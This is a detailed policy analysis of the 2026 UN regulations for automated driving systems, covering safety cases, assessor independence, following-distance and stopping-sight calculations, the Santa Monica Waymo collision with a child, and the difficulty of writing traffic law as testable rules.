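Under the newest international rules, the authority's main job is to judge the manufacturer's explanation of how it knows its system is safe. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 for automated driving systems. Both rest on the view that a regulator can ask for this explanation and examine it, but cannot list good driving behaviours in advance or wait for crash statistics.

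HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), written for the British Department for Transport, advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method for assuring its safety. It proposed that manufacturers instead submit safety case reports, which would let them choose their own methods and still give the regulator a full record to examine. The European Commission's 2022 regulation similarly supplements tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex.

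The lack of a standard method is a good reason not to write one into law, but it also makes it harder for an assessor to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

A safety case adds a written list of assumptions. The manufacturer has to state, for example, how hard the car in front might brake, and defend that figure to an assessor before anyone is hurt.

### Where and when the two regulations apply

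The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

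A country that cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and give the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China's delegate told the drafters in January that the country is preparing a national regulation that builds on the template and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

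Both texts cover systems from Level 3 upwards in cars, vans, buses and lorries. Regulation 185 also covers some light four-wheeled vehicles.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and no authority can approve a vehicle under it until it is. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect sooner, in about a month.

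### The few requirements on driving

The general safety level requires the ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

A few requirements on driving sit below that level, and none sets a numerical following distance. In the draft of January 2026, which the drafters changed only slightly before the vote, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must try to make it less severe. It must also detect and respond to whatever matters for its driving, comply with local traffic rules, react properly to priority vehicles such as ambulances, and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

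These duties apply in normal driving, in critical situations such as sudden braking ahead, and after a failure in the ADS. When the system cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

Regulation 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer choose that distance, as long as the car causes no collision and obeys local law. If a country's traffic code requires a two-second gap, the ADS must keep one. Behaviour rules can therefore still bind the vehicle, but only where a legislature has enacted them.

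The drafters intended this. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### Management, testing, argument and monitoring

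A safety management system is how a company organises itself to find and control risks. The new rules require one that covers development, production and the whole time the vehicles are in use. It must set out who is responsible for safety, how the company assesses risks and how it passes safety requirements on to its suppliers. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.

The manufacturer must then test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulation can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage, but its results depend on the quality of the simulator, so the rules require the manufacturer to show that its simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, shortly before the vote, the drafters proposed also requiring the manufacturer to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The authority assesses the test methods and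 may run its own confirmatory tests.

The safety case brings the results together. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes it as a set of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. The manufacturer divides each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The UN texts also require the case to describe the system, its operational design domain and the safety concept behind its design. An independent reviewer must check the case before the authority assesses it.

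Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them. It must notify the authorities promptly of critical events, send a fuller report soon afterwards and report periodically on wider trends. It must also use what it learns to correct its hazard analysis. An on-board recorder stores safety data, and the last amendments to Global Technical Regulation 26 made it compulsory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

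### A safety case for following distance

Suppose a manufacturer wants its car to stay 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h, a time gap of 1.2 seconds. The main claim in its safety case is that the car will not hit that vehicle if it brakes as hard as it can. The following fragment is invented but uses the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, which calculates a safe following distance from response time and braking.

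| Smaller claim | Evidence | What an assessor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS responds to braking ahead within 0.5 seconds. | 3,000 braking tests, mostly simulated, with no slower response | Did the tests include low sun, and spray from lorries? |
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² wherever the ADS is in use. | Track tests on dry and wet asphalt | Were the tyres new and the seats empty? |
| No vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². | Recordings of ordinary traffic | How many emergency stops do the recordings contain? |
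| The ADS keeps the 20 metres it aims for. | Logs from road tests | How long does the gap stay short after another car cuts in? |
| The ADS leaves more room on slippery roads. | Tests on a low-grip track | Can it detect the lack of grip before it has to brake? |

The argument linking these claims is a calculation. If the first three are true, and the car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² before it responds, the formula gives a safe distance of 17.2 metres, so the proposed 20 metres leaves a margin of 2.8 metres.

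An assessor might find that a fully loaded car with worn tyres brakes at only 5 m/s² in the wet. The safe distance then rises to 22.4 metres, and a car following 20 metres behind would hit the stationary vehicle ahead at about 18 km/h. If the car brakes at the original rate but takes 0.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, the safe distance rises similarly, to 22.0 metres.

Both problems are likely to occur together, because rain makes the road slippery and also causes spray that can blind sensors. With a response of 0.7 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 27.4 metres, which is more than the old UN table requires. The manufacturer could fairly reply that a wet road also limits how hard the car in front can brake. If that car can brake at only 7 m/s², the distance falls to 25.0 metres, which is still too long to support the claim. The manufacturer would have to lengthen the gap in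 rain, restrict the ADS to dry roads or find better evidence about the brakes.

The 3,000 tests are also weaker evidence than they look. Passing them all only limits how high the true rate of late responses could be, just as many miles without a death only limit a fleet's true death rate. The limit here, with 95% confidence, is one case in 1,000. A large fleet that met 5,000 emergency stops a year could still respond late to up to five of them. This limit assumes the tests are independent and resemble real traffic. If most of them use the same simulated radar, one mistake in the radar model affects all of those tests.

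Even a sound safety case can be incomplete. This one covers the risk of hitting the car ahead, but not whether a careful and competent driver would follow at 1.2 seconds or whether the passengers would mind. In a country with a two-second rule, the case fails regardless of the test results, because the legal minimum gap at that speed is 33.3 metres.

Monitoring could test the same claims after launch. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that may give early warning of danger. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded volunteers' driving. They scored various measurements on how well they distinguish crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored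 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that someone shown only the distances from one crash and one stretch of normal driving could pick out the crash about 88% of the time.

That is a good reason for an authority to ask for following-distance data. But the authority can't infer from it which distance is safe for an ADS, because the drivers in the recordings were human and took longer to respond than an ADS would. Since crashes are so rare, even an indicator this good would raise many false alarms for each crash it predicted.

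### Who caused the collision

To enforce a ban on causing collisions, someone has to decide what caused each one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that the ban is absolute, even though other road users behave unpredictably, objects block sensors and no car can stop instantly. It pointed out that a footnote in the text acknowledges how complex causation is, but the requirement makes no allowance for it. The Alliance wanted the rule to refer to unreasonable risk.

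The objection goes too far by including other people's mistakes, since an ADS has not caused a collision in any ordinary sense when another car swerves into its vehicle. The objection is stronger for the ADS's own limitations. If a sensor fails without warning and the car hits a cyclist, the ADS has caused the collision even if the manufacturer had reduced the risk of such a failure as far as reasonably possible.

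In spring 2026 SAE International, the engineering body behind the levels of automation, proposed treating collisions before and after approval differently, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If a vehicle collided with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse and explain the root cause. If the automated driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the factors involved. Collisions after launch would go through the monitoring process, which would take account of the law of the country where they happened.

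This is sensible before approval, because a test crash would lead to a correction without making the system permanently unapprovable. It leaves more unresolved after approval, because countries assign responsibility differently and the same crash could count against the ADS in one country but not in another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's May status report listed three proposals the group had accepted since January, and SAE's was not among them.

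In a later discussion, in July, the experts considered a vehicle that stops because it cannot continue and is involved in a collision while still stationary. They postponed deciding whether its choice of stopping place could have contributed to the collision.

In October Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to see why such a model acted as it did, or to reproduce its behaviour, so they may not find the root cause of a crash. The manufacturer could still show that a retrained model no longer crashes in the same situation. That is weaker evidence than an explanation, because the same flaw may reappear in a slightly different situation.

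### Self-attestation and independent review

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports requiring a safety case, but it warned NHTSA that these documents could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its system was safe enough for public roads. Consumer Reports wants the agency to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the ADS. It also wants companies to report the miles they drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage. It opposes letting a safety case replace compliance with the federal standards.

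The warning is aimed at the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority has to assess the case before sale, so no manufacturer can approve its own system. But the review before that assessment is less certain to be independent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the text does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they accept a case and the system later proves unsafe.

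The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company. It says outside reviewers would need access to trade secrets and might be scarce. An internal reviewer knows the software better and can question the engineers who wrote it. But that reviewer is paid by a company that loses money each month the launch is delayed, which is the conflict of interest that worries Consumer Reports. Internal review is useful for finding mistakes, but it can't replace outside assessment.

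The Alliance and Consumer Reports draw opposite conclusions from the same shortage of expertise. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the rules envisage, and that American regulators should therefore audit documents and concentrate on problems after launch. Consumer Reports would say that this approach leads to self-attestation. The Alliance may well be right about capacity, but that doesn't make a manufacturer's judgement of its own work more reliable. The shortage is a better reason to train assessors or limit the size of early fleets than to do without a review.

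### Rules about simulation and staff

Industry objects that the simulation rules control how a manufacturer works instead of what it achieves. The Alliance calls the requirements "extremely prescriptive" because in places they cover the qualifications of individual employees who work on the simulator. However, the rules include no benchmark for how much testing is enough. Manufacturers have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the rules set no number of scenarios, which the Alliance says leaves manufacturers with an infinite number to test.

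The point about qualifications is partly right, since well-qualified people can build a poor simulator. A more direct check is to have the manufacturer predict the results of a track test beforehand. In the following-distance example, the manufacturer could use the simulator to predict how far the loaded car travels before it stops on wet asphalt, and an assessor could then measure the distance. This works for brakes and many sensors, but less well for the simulated behaviour of other people, such as how often a driver in the next lane moves across without signalling. To check that, the assessor has to look at the team's data and methods, so some requirements on process are hard to avoid.

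The Alliance's more serious objection is that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety. A company can hold every required meeting and still accept a bad assumption about worn tyres. To guard against this, the rules require a safety case as well as a management system, and the Alliance agrees that the case should be the main proof of safety. But the case also needs a threshold, and the one in the rules is freedom from unreasonable risk, which two competent assessors could judge differently.

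The Alliance would like measurable criteria based on scenarios. These would make decisions more consistent but also bring back the problem that a system can pass the chosen scenarios and fail in others.

### Whether an assessor can disagree

An assessor who doubts a claim needs enough knowledge to say why and enough access to check, but may lack one or both. The case may run to thousands of pages, and the manufacturer's engineers will have spent years on a system that the assessor sees for a few weeks or months.

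Under mutual recognition, a weak approval authority in one country can affect others. In January Switzerland asked whether an authority receiving an approval from abroad would also have to meet the competency requirements. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval would. This saves every country from repeating the work, but a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding and then sell the vehicle in other countries that apply the regulation.

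Assessors need access to information that manufacturers want to keep secret. The Alliance wants manufacturers to disclose only the minimum an assessment needs, under confidentiality agreements, which is reasonable for source code and suppliers' contracts. It also says that information from assessing a competitor's system must not influence an assessment. Taken strictly, that would stop assessors from using their experience. An assessor who has seen four companies test for spray from lorries can more easily notice that a fifth has not, and can ask about it without revealing anyone's design.

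Some changes to the guidance could also make assessment more superficial. In July the experts considered a proposal to delete an expectation that manufacturers actively develop their staff's competence through structured training. The new wording would focus on whether the manufacturer has training plans and maintains them. A similar proposal replaced a reference to "effective" communication channels with a reference to their existence. Its stated purpose was to streamline the text. A plan's existence is easier to check than its effect, but an auditor who checks only for a plan learns little about whether the staff can do their jobs.

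The structure of the rules also needs work. A British paper in September found requirements with no matching assessment provision, which may leave an assessor unsure how to test compliance. It also found assessment provisions with no matching requirement, so a manufacturer that failed one could ask what the legal basis was.

Two other proposals would change what the assessor examines. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined approving an ADS separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. One assessment could then serve several car models, but the ADS supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could become unclear which of them was legally responsible. The Netherlands has suggested an AI management system, which would regulate AI through the company's procedures and avoid re-approving each software update. This would suit software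 that changes every few weeks, but the authority would be approving the procedure for changing how a car drives without examining the changes themselves.

### Before the first approvals

Nobody has experience with these assessments yet. The first workshop on putting the two regulations into practice, held on 15 October 2026, was organisational. It confirmed Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs and invited participants to submit questions. The workshops will run until November 2028, so participants should be able to compare real approvals if authorities grant any in 2027.

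Assessors will probably start without settled guidance. In July, the experts met in Brussels and worked through nearly 60 requests to change the guidance document, which is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party sent the document to the World Forum in November. Adoption is planned for March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect.

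A second phase of drafting, which begins in The Hague on 7 December, will consider changes to both regulations, including the rules on safety cases, monitoring and end-to-end AI. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. It is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.

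## Whether caution in uncertain situations can be written down

A parked van can hide a child from both the driver and the sensors of an approaching car. A careful driver slows down a little when passing the van, and much more if it is outside a school. A behaviour rule would have to specify how much, and supporters of the other approaches doubt that a regulator can do so in advance.

### Stopping within the distance the car can see

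The simplest cautious rule is that a car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. At speed v, the car covers a distance vt during its response time t. It then needs a further v²/2b to stop, where b is its braking. At the highest permitted speed, these two distances add up to the clear distance d:

vt + v²/2b = d

Multiplying by 2b gives the quadratic equation v² + 2btv − 2bd = 0, and its positive solution is:

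v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd)

An ADS that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² may drive at up to 39 km/h with 15 metres of clear road, but only up to 19 km/h with 5 metres. The table compares this system with a human driver who brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds.

| Clear distance (m) | Highest speed, 0.5 s response (km/h) | Highest speed, 1.5 s response (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 10 |
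| 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 15 | 39 | 26 |
| 30 | 58 | 43 |
| 50 | 78 | 62 |

UN Regulation 157 already limits speed in this way on motorways, where the clear distance is usually the range of the sensors. In a city, the relevant distance is to the nearest place from which somebody could step into the car's path. Beside a row of parked vehicles, that is often a few metres.

The rule becomes almost impossible to satisfy close to the van. If the car passes one metre from the van and a child runs out at 3 metres per second, the child reaches the car's path in a third of a second, before the brakes act. The car would have to keep slowing as it approached the van's front corner, until it was barely moving. Even at a steady 19 km/h, the car would take 94 seconds to drive along a 500-metre street, compared with 45 seconds at 40 km/h. Hardly anyone drives like this, and a robotaxi that did would hold up the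 traffic behind it.

Exceeding the limit is dangerous, though, if a child does appear. If the child is 5 metres ahead, a car travelling at 19 km/h can barely stop in time. A car travelling at 25 km/h hits the child at 20 km/h, and one travelling at 30 km/h hits the child at 28 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h reaches the child before it has begun to brake.

American courts have long applied a version of this rule, the "assured clear distance ahead" doctrine. It requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017, *Vehicle automation and freeway 'pipeline' capacity*). Drivers routinely break it. To avoid hitting a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road at night, they would have to drive no faster than about 20 mph, far below the posted limit on many such roads. Courts have nevertheless found drivers negligent for breaking the rule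 at night.

The doctrine has an exception for sudden emergencies. A driver is generally not liable for hitting a child who darts out from behind stopped vehicles, provided the driver was going at a reasonable speed. But a court still has to decide what speed was reasonable beside those vehicles, which was the original question. Courts have also refused the exception for things a driver should expect, such as the crest of a hill that hides the road beyond. Arguably, a driver should also expect a child to step out from a line of cars outside a school in the morning.

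### How much risk to accept

Relaxing the rule means letting a car pass some vans too fast to stop if a child runs out. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a child is to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car travelling at 40 km/h would hit a child once in 10 million passes on a quiet street and once in 10,000 outside a school at the start of the day. A designer who accepts one collision in a million passes can keep the car at 40 km/h on the quiet street but has to slow it down outside the school. A designer who accepts only one in 100 million has to slow it down in both places.

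Given enough data, a manufacturer could estimate how often children run out into the road. The statistics are the same as for deaths per mile, so showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 10 million per pass takes about 30 million passes in which no child runs out. Large fleets can collect that much data, but a regulator would need their help.

However, no amount of data can show how much risk is acceptable. Even if the risk were one collision in a million passes, a fleet that passed 10 million parked vans a week would have 10 such collisions a week. The designer also has to weigh the delay to everyone else against how badly a collision would hurt the child, which depends on the speed of impact.

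### The crash in Santa Monica

A regulator faces this question after a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The facts come mainly from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

At about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo car was driving along 24th Street, having just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

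Police said the child had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The weather was clear and the road was dry.

The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before the crash, though the safety board does not say this.

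According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. If it had been doing 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, and had responded as quickly and braked as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here is at least 17² − 6², or 253, and 15² is only 225.

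If the car took 0.5 seconds to respond and braked at 6 m/s², she appeared about 8 metres ahead of it, and it would have needed 7.1 metres to stop from 15 mph. Had she appeared a metre closer, it could not have stopped in time from 15 mph either. On the same assumptions, the car was about 4 metres past the 15 mph zone when she appeared. It could have gained 2 mph over that distance with brisk but ordinary acceleration, so Santa Monica Next's inference is plausible but unproven.

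NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) says it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. The agency also expects to look at how the ADS is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits and what the car did after the impact. A car can therefore obey the speed limit and still fail NHTSA's test. Axios reports that Waymo says the car performed exactly as planned, in which case the question is whether the plan was cautious enough.

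The agency asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them, whether its approach varies from place to place, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The published copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

An outcome standard would hardly have registered this crash, which added one minor injury to the fleet's record.

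### What Waymo's comparison with a human leaves out

Waymo also said that a peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The announcement doesn't name the model, but it is probably NIEON, Waymo's reference driver.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues divide safe driving into two parts. Conflict avoidance is what a driver does before a conflict arises, such as keeping to the speed limit and allowing for blocked views. Collision avoidance is the emergency braking or steering after someone does something unexpected. NIEON models only collision avoidance. In each simulation, it starts with the speed and position that the ADS had chosen.

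It is useful for that purpose. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, tested both drivers in 16 conflicts from the company's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the software reduced the risk of serious injury by more than NIEON did in every case.

If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, the simulated driver was also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Assuming both braked at 6 m/s², the simulated driver hit her at 14 mph because they began braking about a third of a second later than the ADS. A human who reacted just as late but was travelling at 13 mph would have stopped in time. NHTSA is in effect asking whether a cautious driver would have been going more slowly, which cannot be determined using a model that copies the car's speed.

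A later model might capture caution in uncertain situations. In June, Waymo (2026) presented a new simulated driver called ReD, and it says it could extend the model beyond collision avoidance, for example to how drivers adapt their behaviour. Waymo would then need data on how fast careful people drive past schools at drop-off time.

### Why traffic law gives no ready answer

Every country has a traffic code that writers of behaviour rules can start from, but much of the wording in these codes is as open as that of the following-distance laws. In Nevada, for example, a driver who has to give way when entering a highway must wait until it is possible to proceed "with reasonable safety", which the law does not define.

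Words such as "reasonable and prudent" allow very different driving. In *Bounds on Permissible Automated Vehicle Behavior on Virginia Freeways*, Goodall (2020) looked for the following distance that this Virginia standard requires. Calculations based on the assured clear distance doctrine mostly give between 0.6 and 2.6 seconds at 65 mph, measured from one front bumper to the next. The result depends mainly on how hard each vehicle is assumed to brake. The state's non-binding driver's manual recommends four seconds.

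Part of the disagreement is over whether the doctrine covers hidden objects. On a weak reading, a driver only has to avoid the vehicle ahead. On a strong reading, the driver must also be able to stop for a box that becomes visible only after the lorry ahead has driven over it. At 55 mph, with braking of about 5 m/s², this takes a gap of 2.46 seconds even before any reaction time, and few drivers leave that much. Le Vine and colleagues, cited by Goodall, calculated that drivers on one Californian freeway were breaking the doctrine 1.5% of the time if their reaction time was 0.5 seconds, and 49% of the time if it was 1.75 seconds.

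Traffic rules can also conflict. Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least 300 feet before turning. Another rule forbids drivers to travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. Drivers can obey both rules by signalling before they enter the lane, but only if entering the lane and turning count as one manoeuvre. The signalling rule also has no exception for drivers who join a road less than 300 feet before their next turn.

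Drivers also break some rules with general approval, such as when they cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry blocking the lane, whether or not the law makes an exception. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles recognises that human drivers occasionally have to break a rule, and that it may be difficult to build the judgement this takes into an ADS. Police and courts can overlook a driver's sensible breach after the event, but a developer has to decide beforehand which breaches the software may commit, and that decision is then on record.

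This record may make manufacturers more cautious than drivers. Le Vine and colleagues argue that a company whose cars copied the short gaps people leave on busy freeways could face more liability than it would accept. The code would leave little doubt about why the car followed so closely, and a jury might have less sympathy for a company than for a person who made a split-second mistake. If this argument is right, vague standards may produce slow, hesitant cars instead of the flexible driving their supporters hope for.

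### Two translations of the same traffic rules

Motional, a robotaxi developer, and Kontrol, a company whose software checks driving against traffic law, tested how far their engineers would agree on what a rule means. A team from each company worked separately on the same two Nevada rules, one on giving way at junctions and one on turn signals. For each rule, the teams had to state its purpose, when it applied and a logical condition for breaking it, and could add a measure of how serious a breach was.

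The teams used much the same mathematics but made different assumptions. Motional tried to capture the purpose of each rule, so its versions were broader and stricter. For instance, it added a maximum distance for signalling that is not in the Nevada rule. Kontrol kept to the text and assumed that other laws covered anything missing.

Giving way was the harder rule to translate, because the law doesn't define it. The engineers had to decide who goes first when two cars arrive together, or at very different speeds. They also had to decide whether the waiting car must stay out of the whole junction or only out of the area where the two paths cross. In a large junction, that choice can determine whether a manoeuvre is legal. To apply the rule while driving, the software also has to predict where the other car will go, and there is no standard way to do this.

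The turn-signal rule also raised problems, although it looked easier because it gives distances. It applies whenever a driver turns "from a direct course", which, taken literally, includes following a bend in the road. The required distance depends on whether the car is in a business or residential district, so the ADS needs a map that shows these districts. Software that checks the driving in real time may have data for only a short stretch of the journey, so it can miss the moment when the signal came on.

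The experiment shows that a numerical rule can still leave room for interpretation. It doesn't show how large the disagreement is in practice, because it covered two rules and two teams, and the companies did not publish a detailed comparison of the formulas or count how often they would give different results on real driving. Neither rule was about hidden hazards, for which the law gives even less guidance.

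The companies concluded that society, as well as developers, should decide how vehicles should drive, and called for a public process to do so. Britain's Law Commissions reached a similar view when the developer Five AI proposed a "digital highway code". They thought such a code might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce", and later recommended a forum where developers and government could discuss how to adapt the rules.

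### Formal logic and ranked rules

Other researchers have translated traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for stating exactly what must be true at every moment or at some later moment. A speed limit becomes v(t) ≤ v_max(t) at all times t, where v is the vehicle's speed and v_max is the posted limit.

Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German rules on overtaking in 2017 to specify who is legally accountable. They found that lawyers and engineers would first have to clarify terms such as "safe distance". Maierhofer and colleagues formalised selected German motorway rules in 2020 and argued that court decisions should make the wording more concrete. In the same year, Karimi and Duggirala formalised the right-of-way rules from California's driver handbook for junctions without signs or signals. Hekmatnejad and colleagues had already formalised Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which was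 easier because it began as mathematics.

Temporal logic could express the rule about stopping within sight just as exactly, by replacing the posted limit with the formula for v. Somebody would still have to supply values for braking and response time, and a list of the places where a person might be hidden. Logic also doesn't help decide when the car may exceed the resulting speed.

Driving rules can conflict, and in 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" to decide which rule should give way. Motional uses this approach. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority and gives each a measure of how badly a planned path breaks it, such as the number of metres driven over a line. The software compares the possible paths on the most important rule and considers a lower rule only if they are equal on the higher ones. Rulebooks can include good driving habits that no law requires.

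Suppose a van blocks the lane, the oncoming lane is empty, and the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, not to cross a solid line and to make progress. Waiting and overtaking avoid collisions equally well, but overtaking means crossing the solid line, so the car stays behind the van however long it is there. If the designer ranks making progress above not crossing the line, the car overtakes, but it will also cross a solid line to save one second. To get sensible behaviour, the designer has to add a threshold, for example by counting only delays of more than 30 seconds as a failure to make progress.

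A car passing a parked van that may hide a child needs a threshold below which it ignores the risk. If its rules always put avoiding collisions ahead of avoiding delay, and they measure collision risk by probability, then any reduction in that probability justifies any delay, and the car must drive very slowly past every parked van. It can drive normally only if the designer treats probabilities below the threshold as zero. A rulebook makes the threshold visible but doesn't determine what it should be.

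An autonomous vehicle can be dangerous if it prioritizes hazards wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards as one possible reason Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones.

### Who should choose the speed

Supporters of public rules can point out that companies still choose the speed when no rule sets it. Every ADS passes stopped cars outside schools at some speed, and in Santa Monica it was 17 mph. Even if the software learned that speed from data, the company can measure it in simulation and decides whether to release the software. The choice affects pedestrians who never agreed to it. Pedestrians currently can't find out what the company chose, because the published version of Waymo's answers to NHTSA is blank.

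Opponents reply that no published number can suit every case. The right speed beside a parked van depends on how far away the car passes, how quickly it responds, how hard it can brake, the time of day and whether children are about. A table with a row for every combination would be almost as complicated as the software. A single number would either hold back the better systems or be unsafe for those slowest to respond. Pedestrians might also step out more often if they knew that robotaxis always slowed down beside parked cars, and the risk estimate behind the number would then be wrong.

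Both sides can cite the Santa Monica crash. Traffic law already sets a lower speed limit near schools, which was 15 mph on the adjacent stretch of road. If that zone had extended past the place where the girl crossed and the car had obeyed the limit, the car would probably have stopped in time. But the zone ended at a fixed point, while the line of cars from which children might emerge continued beyond it. A driver who watched the road as well as the signs would have had reason to stay at or below 15 mph.

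A regulator could also prescribe what the ADS must assume and let that determine the speed. Regulation 157 already requires an ADS to assume that a fast car is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. A similar rule could require it to assume that, near a school at opening and closing times, a child may run out at 3 metres per second from behind any stopped vehicle. Since no speed rules out a collision at very short range, the regulator would also have to limit the speed of impact. If the child appears 5 metres ahead, a maximum impact speed of 10 km/h would let the car in the table drive at 21 km/h, and a car with a slower response would have to drive more slowly. The same rule could therefore apply to cars of differing ability without a separate speed limit for each.

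This answers the objection about differing cars better than the one about differing streets, because the regulator would still have to say where and when the assumption applies. A government may also be reluctant to publish the speed at which a car may hit a child, although it implicitly makes a similar choice whenever it sets a speed limit.

The case for a written rule requiring caution is strongest around schools, because the law already gives them special treatment and children arrive and leave at known times. On an ordinary street with parked vans, the regulator would first need to know how often people step into the road, and most of that data belongs to the companies it would be regulating.

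## Whether a driving standard can be tested objectively

In the United States, a federal rule on caution near schools would face a further obstacle, because the law requires every federal vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA can ask whether the car in the Santa Monica crash "exercised appropriate caution" because the agency can order a recall for a dangerous defect without relying on a standard. But it could not put those words in a standard and require manufacturers to certify that their cars comply.

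### The airbag case

The leading definition of "objective" comes from a dispute about crash-test dummies. By 1971 NHTSA had adopted a standard requiring cars built from August 1975 to protect their occupants in a crash even if they weren't wearing seat belts, which in practice meant airbags. A car would pass if instruments in a dummy recorded forces below set limits in tests such as a 30 mph crash into a barrier.

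When the carmakers sued, the Sixth Circuit accepted in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) that the agency could demand technology that did not yet exist, but it rejected the test dummy. The court held that an objective test must be able to give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. The test must also show decisively, through a rational procedure, whether the product complies, and the result must come from measuring instruments rather than anyone's opinion.

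The court rejected the dummy because its specifications were too loose. They allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces measured in the head, and they were similarly loose about the chest. Two laboratories could follow the specifications, build different dummies and get different results from the same car. NHTSA had promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if it concluded that the dummies explained the difference in results. The court called this promise illusory because it replaced a measurement with the agency's judgement.

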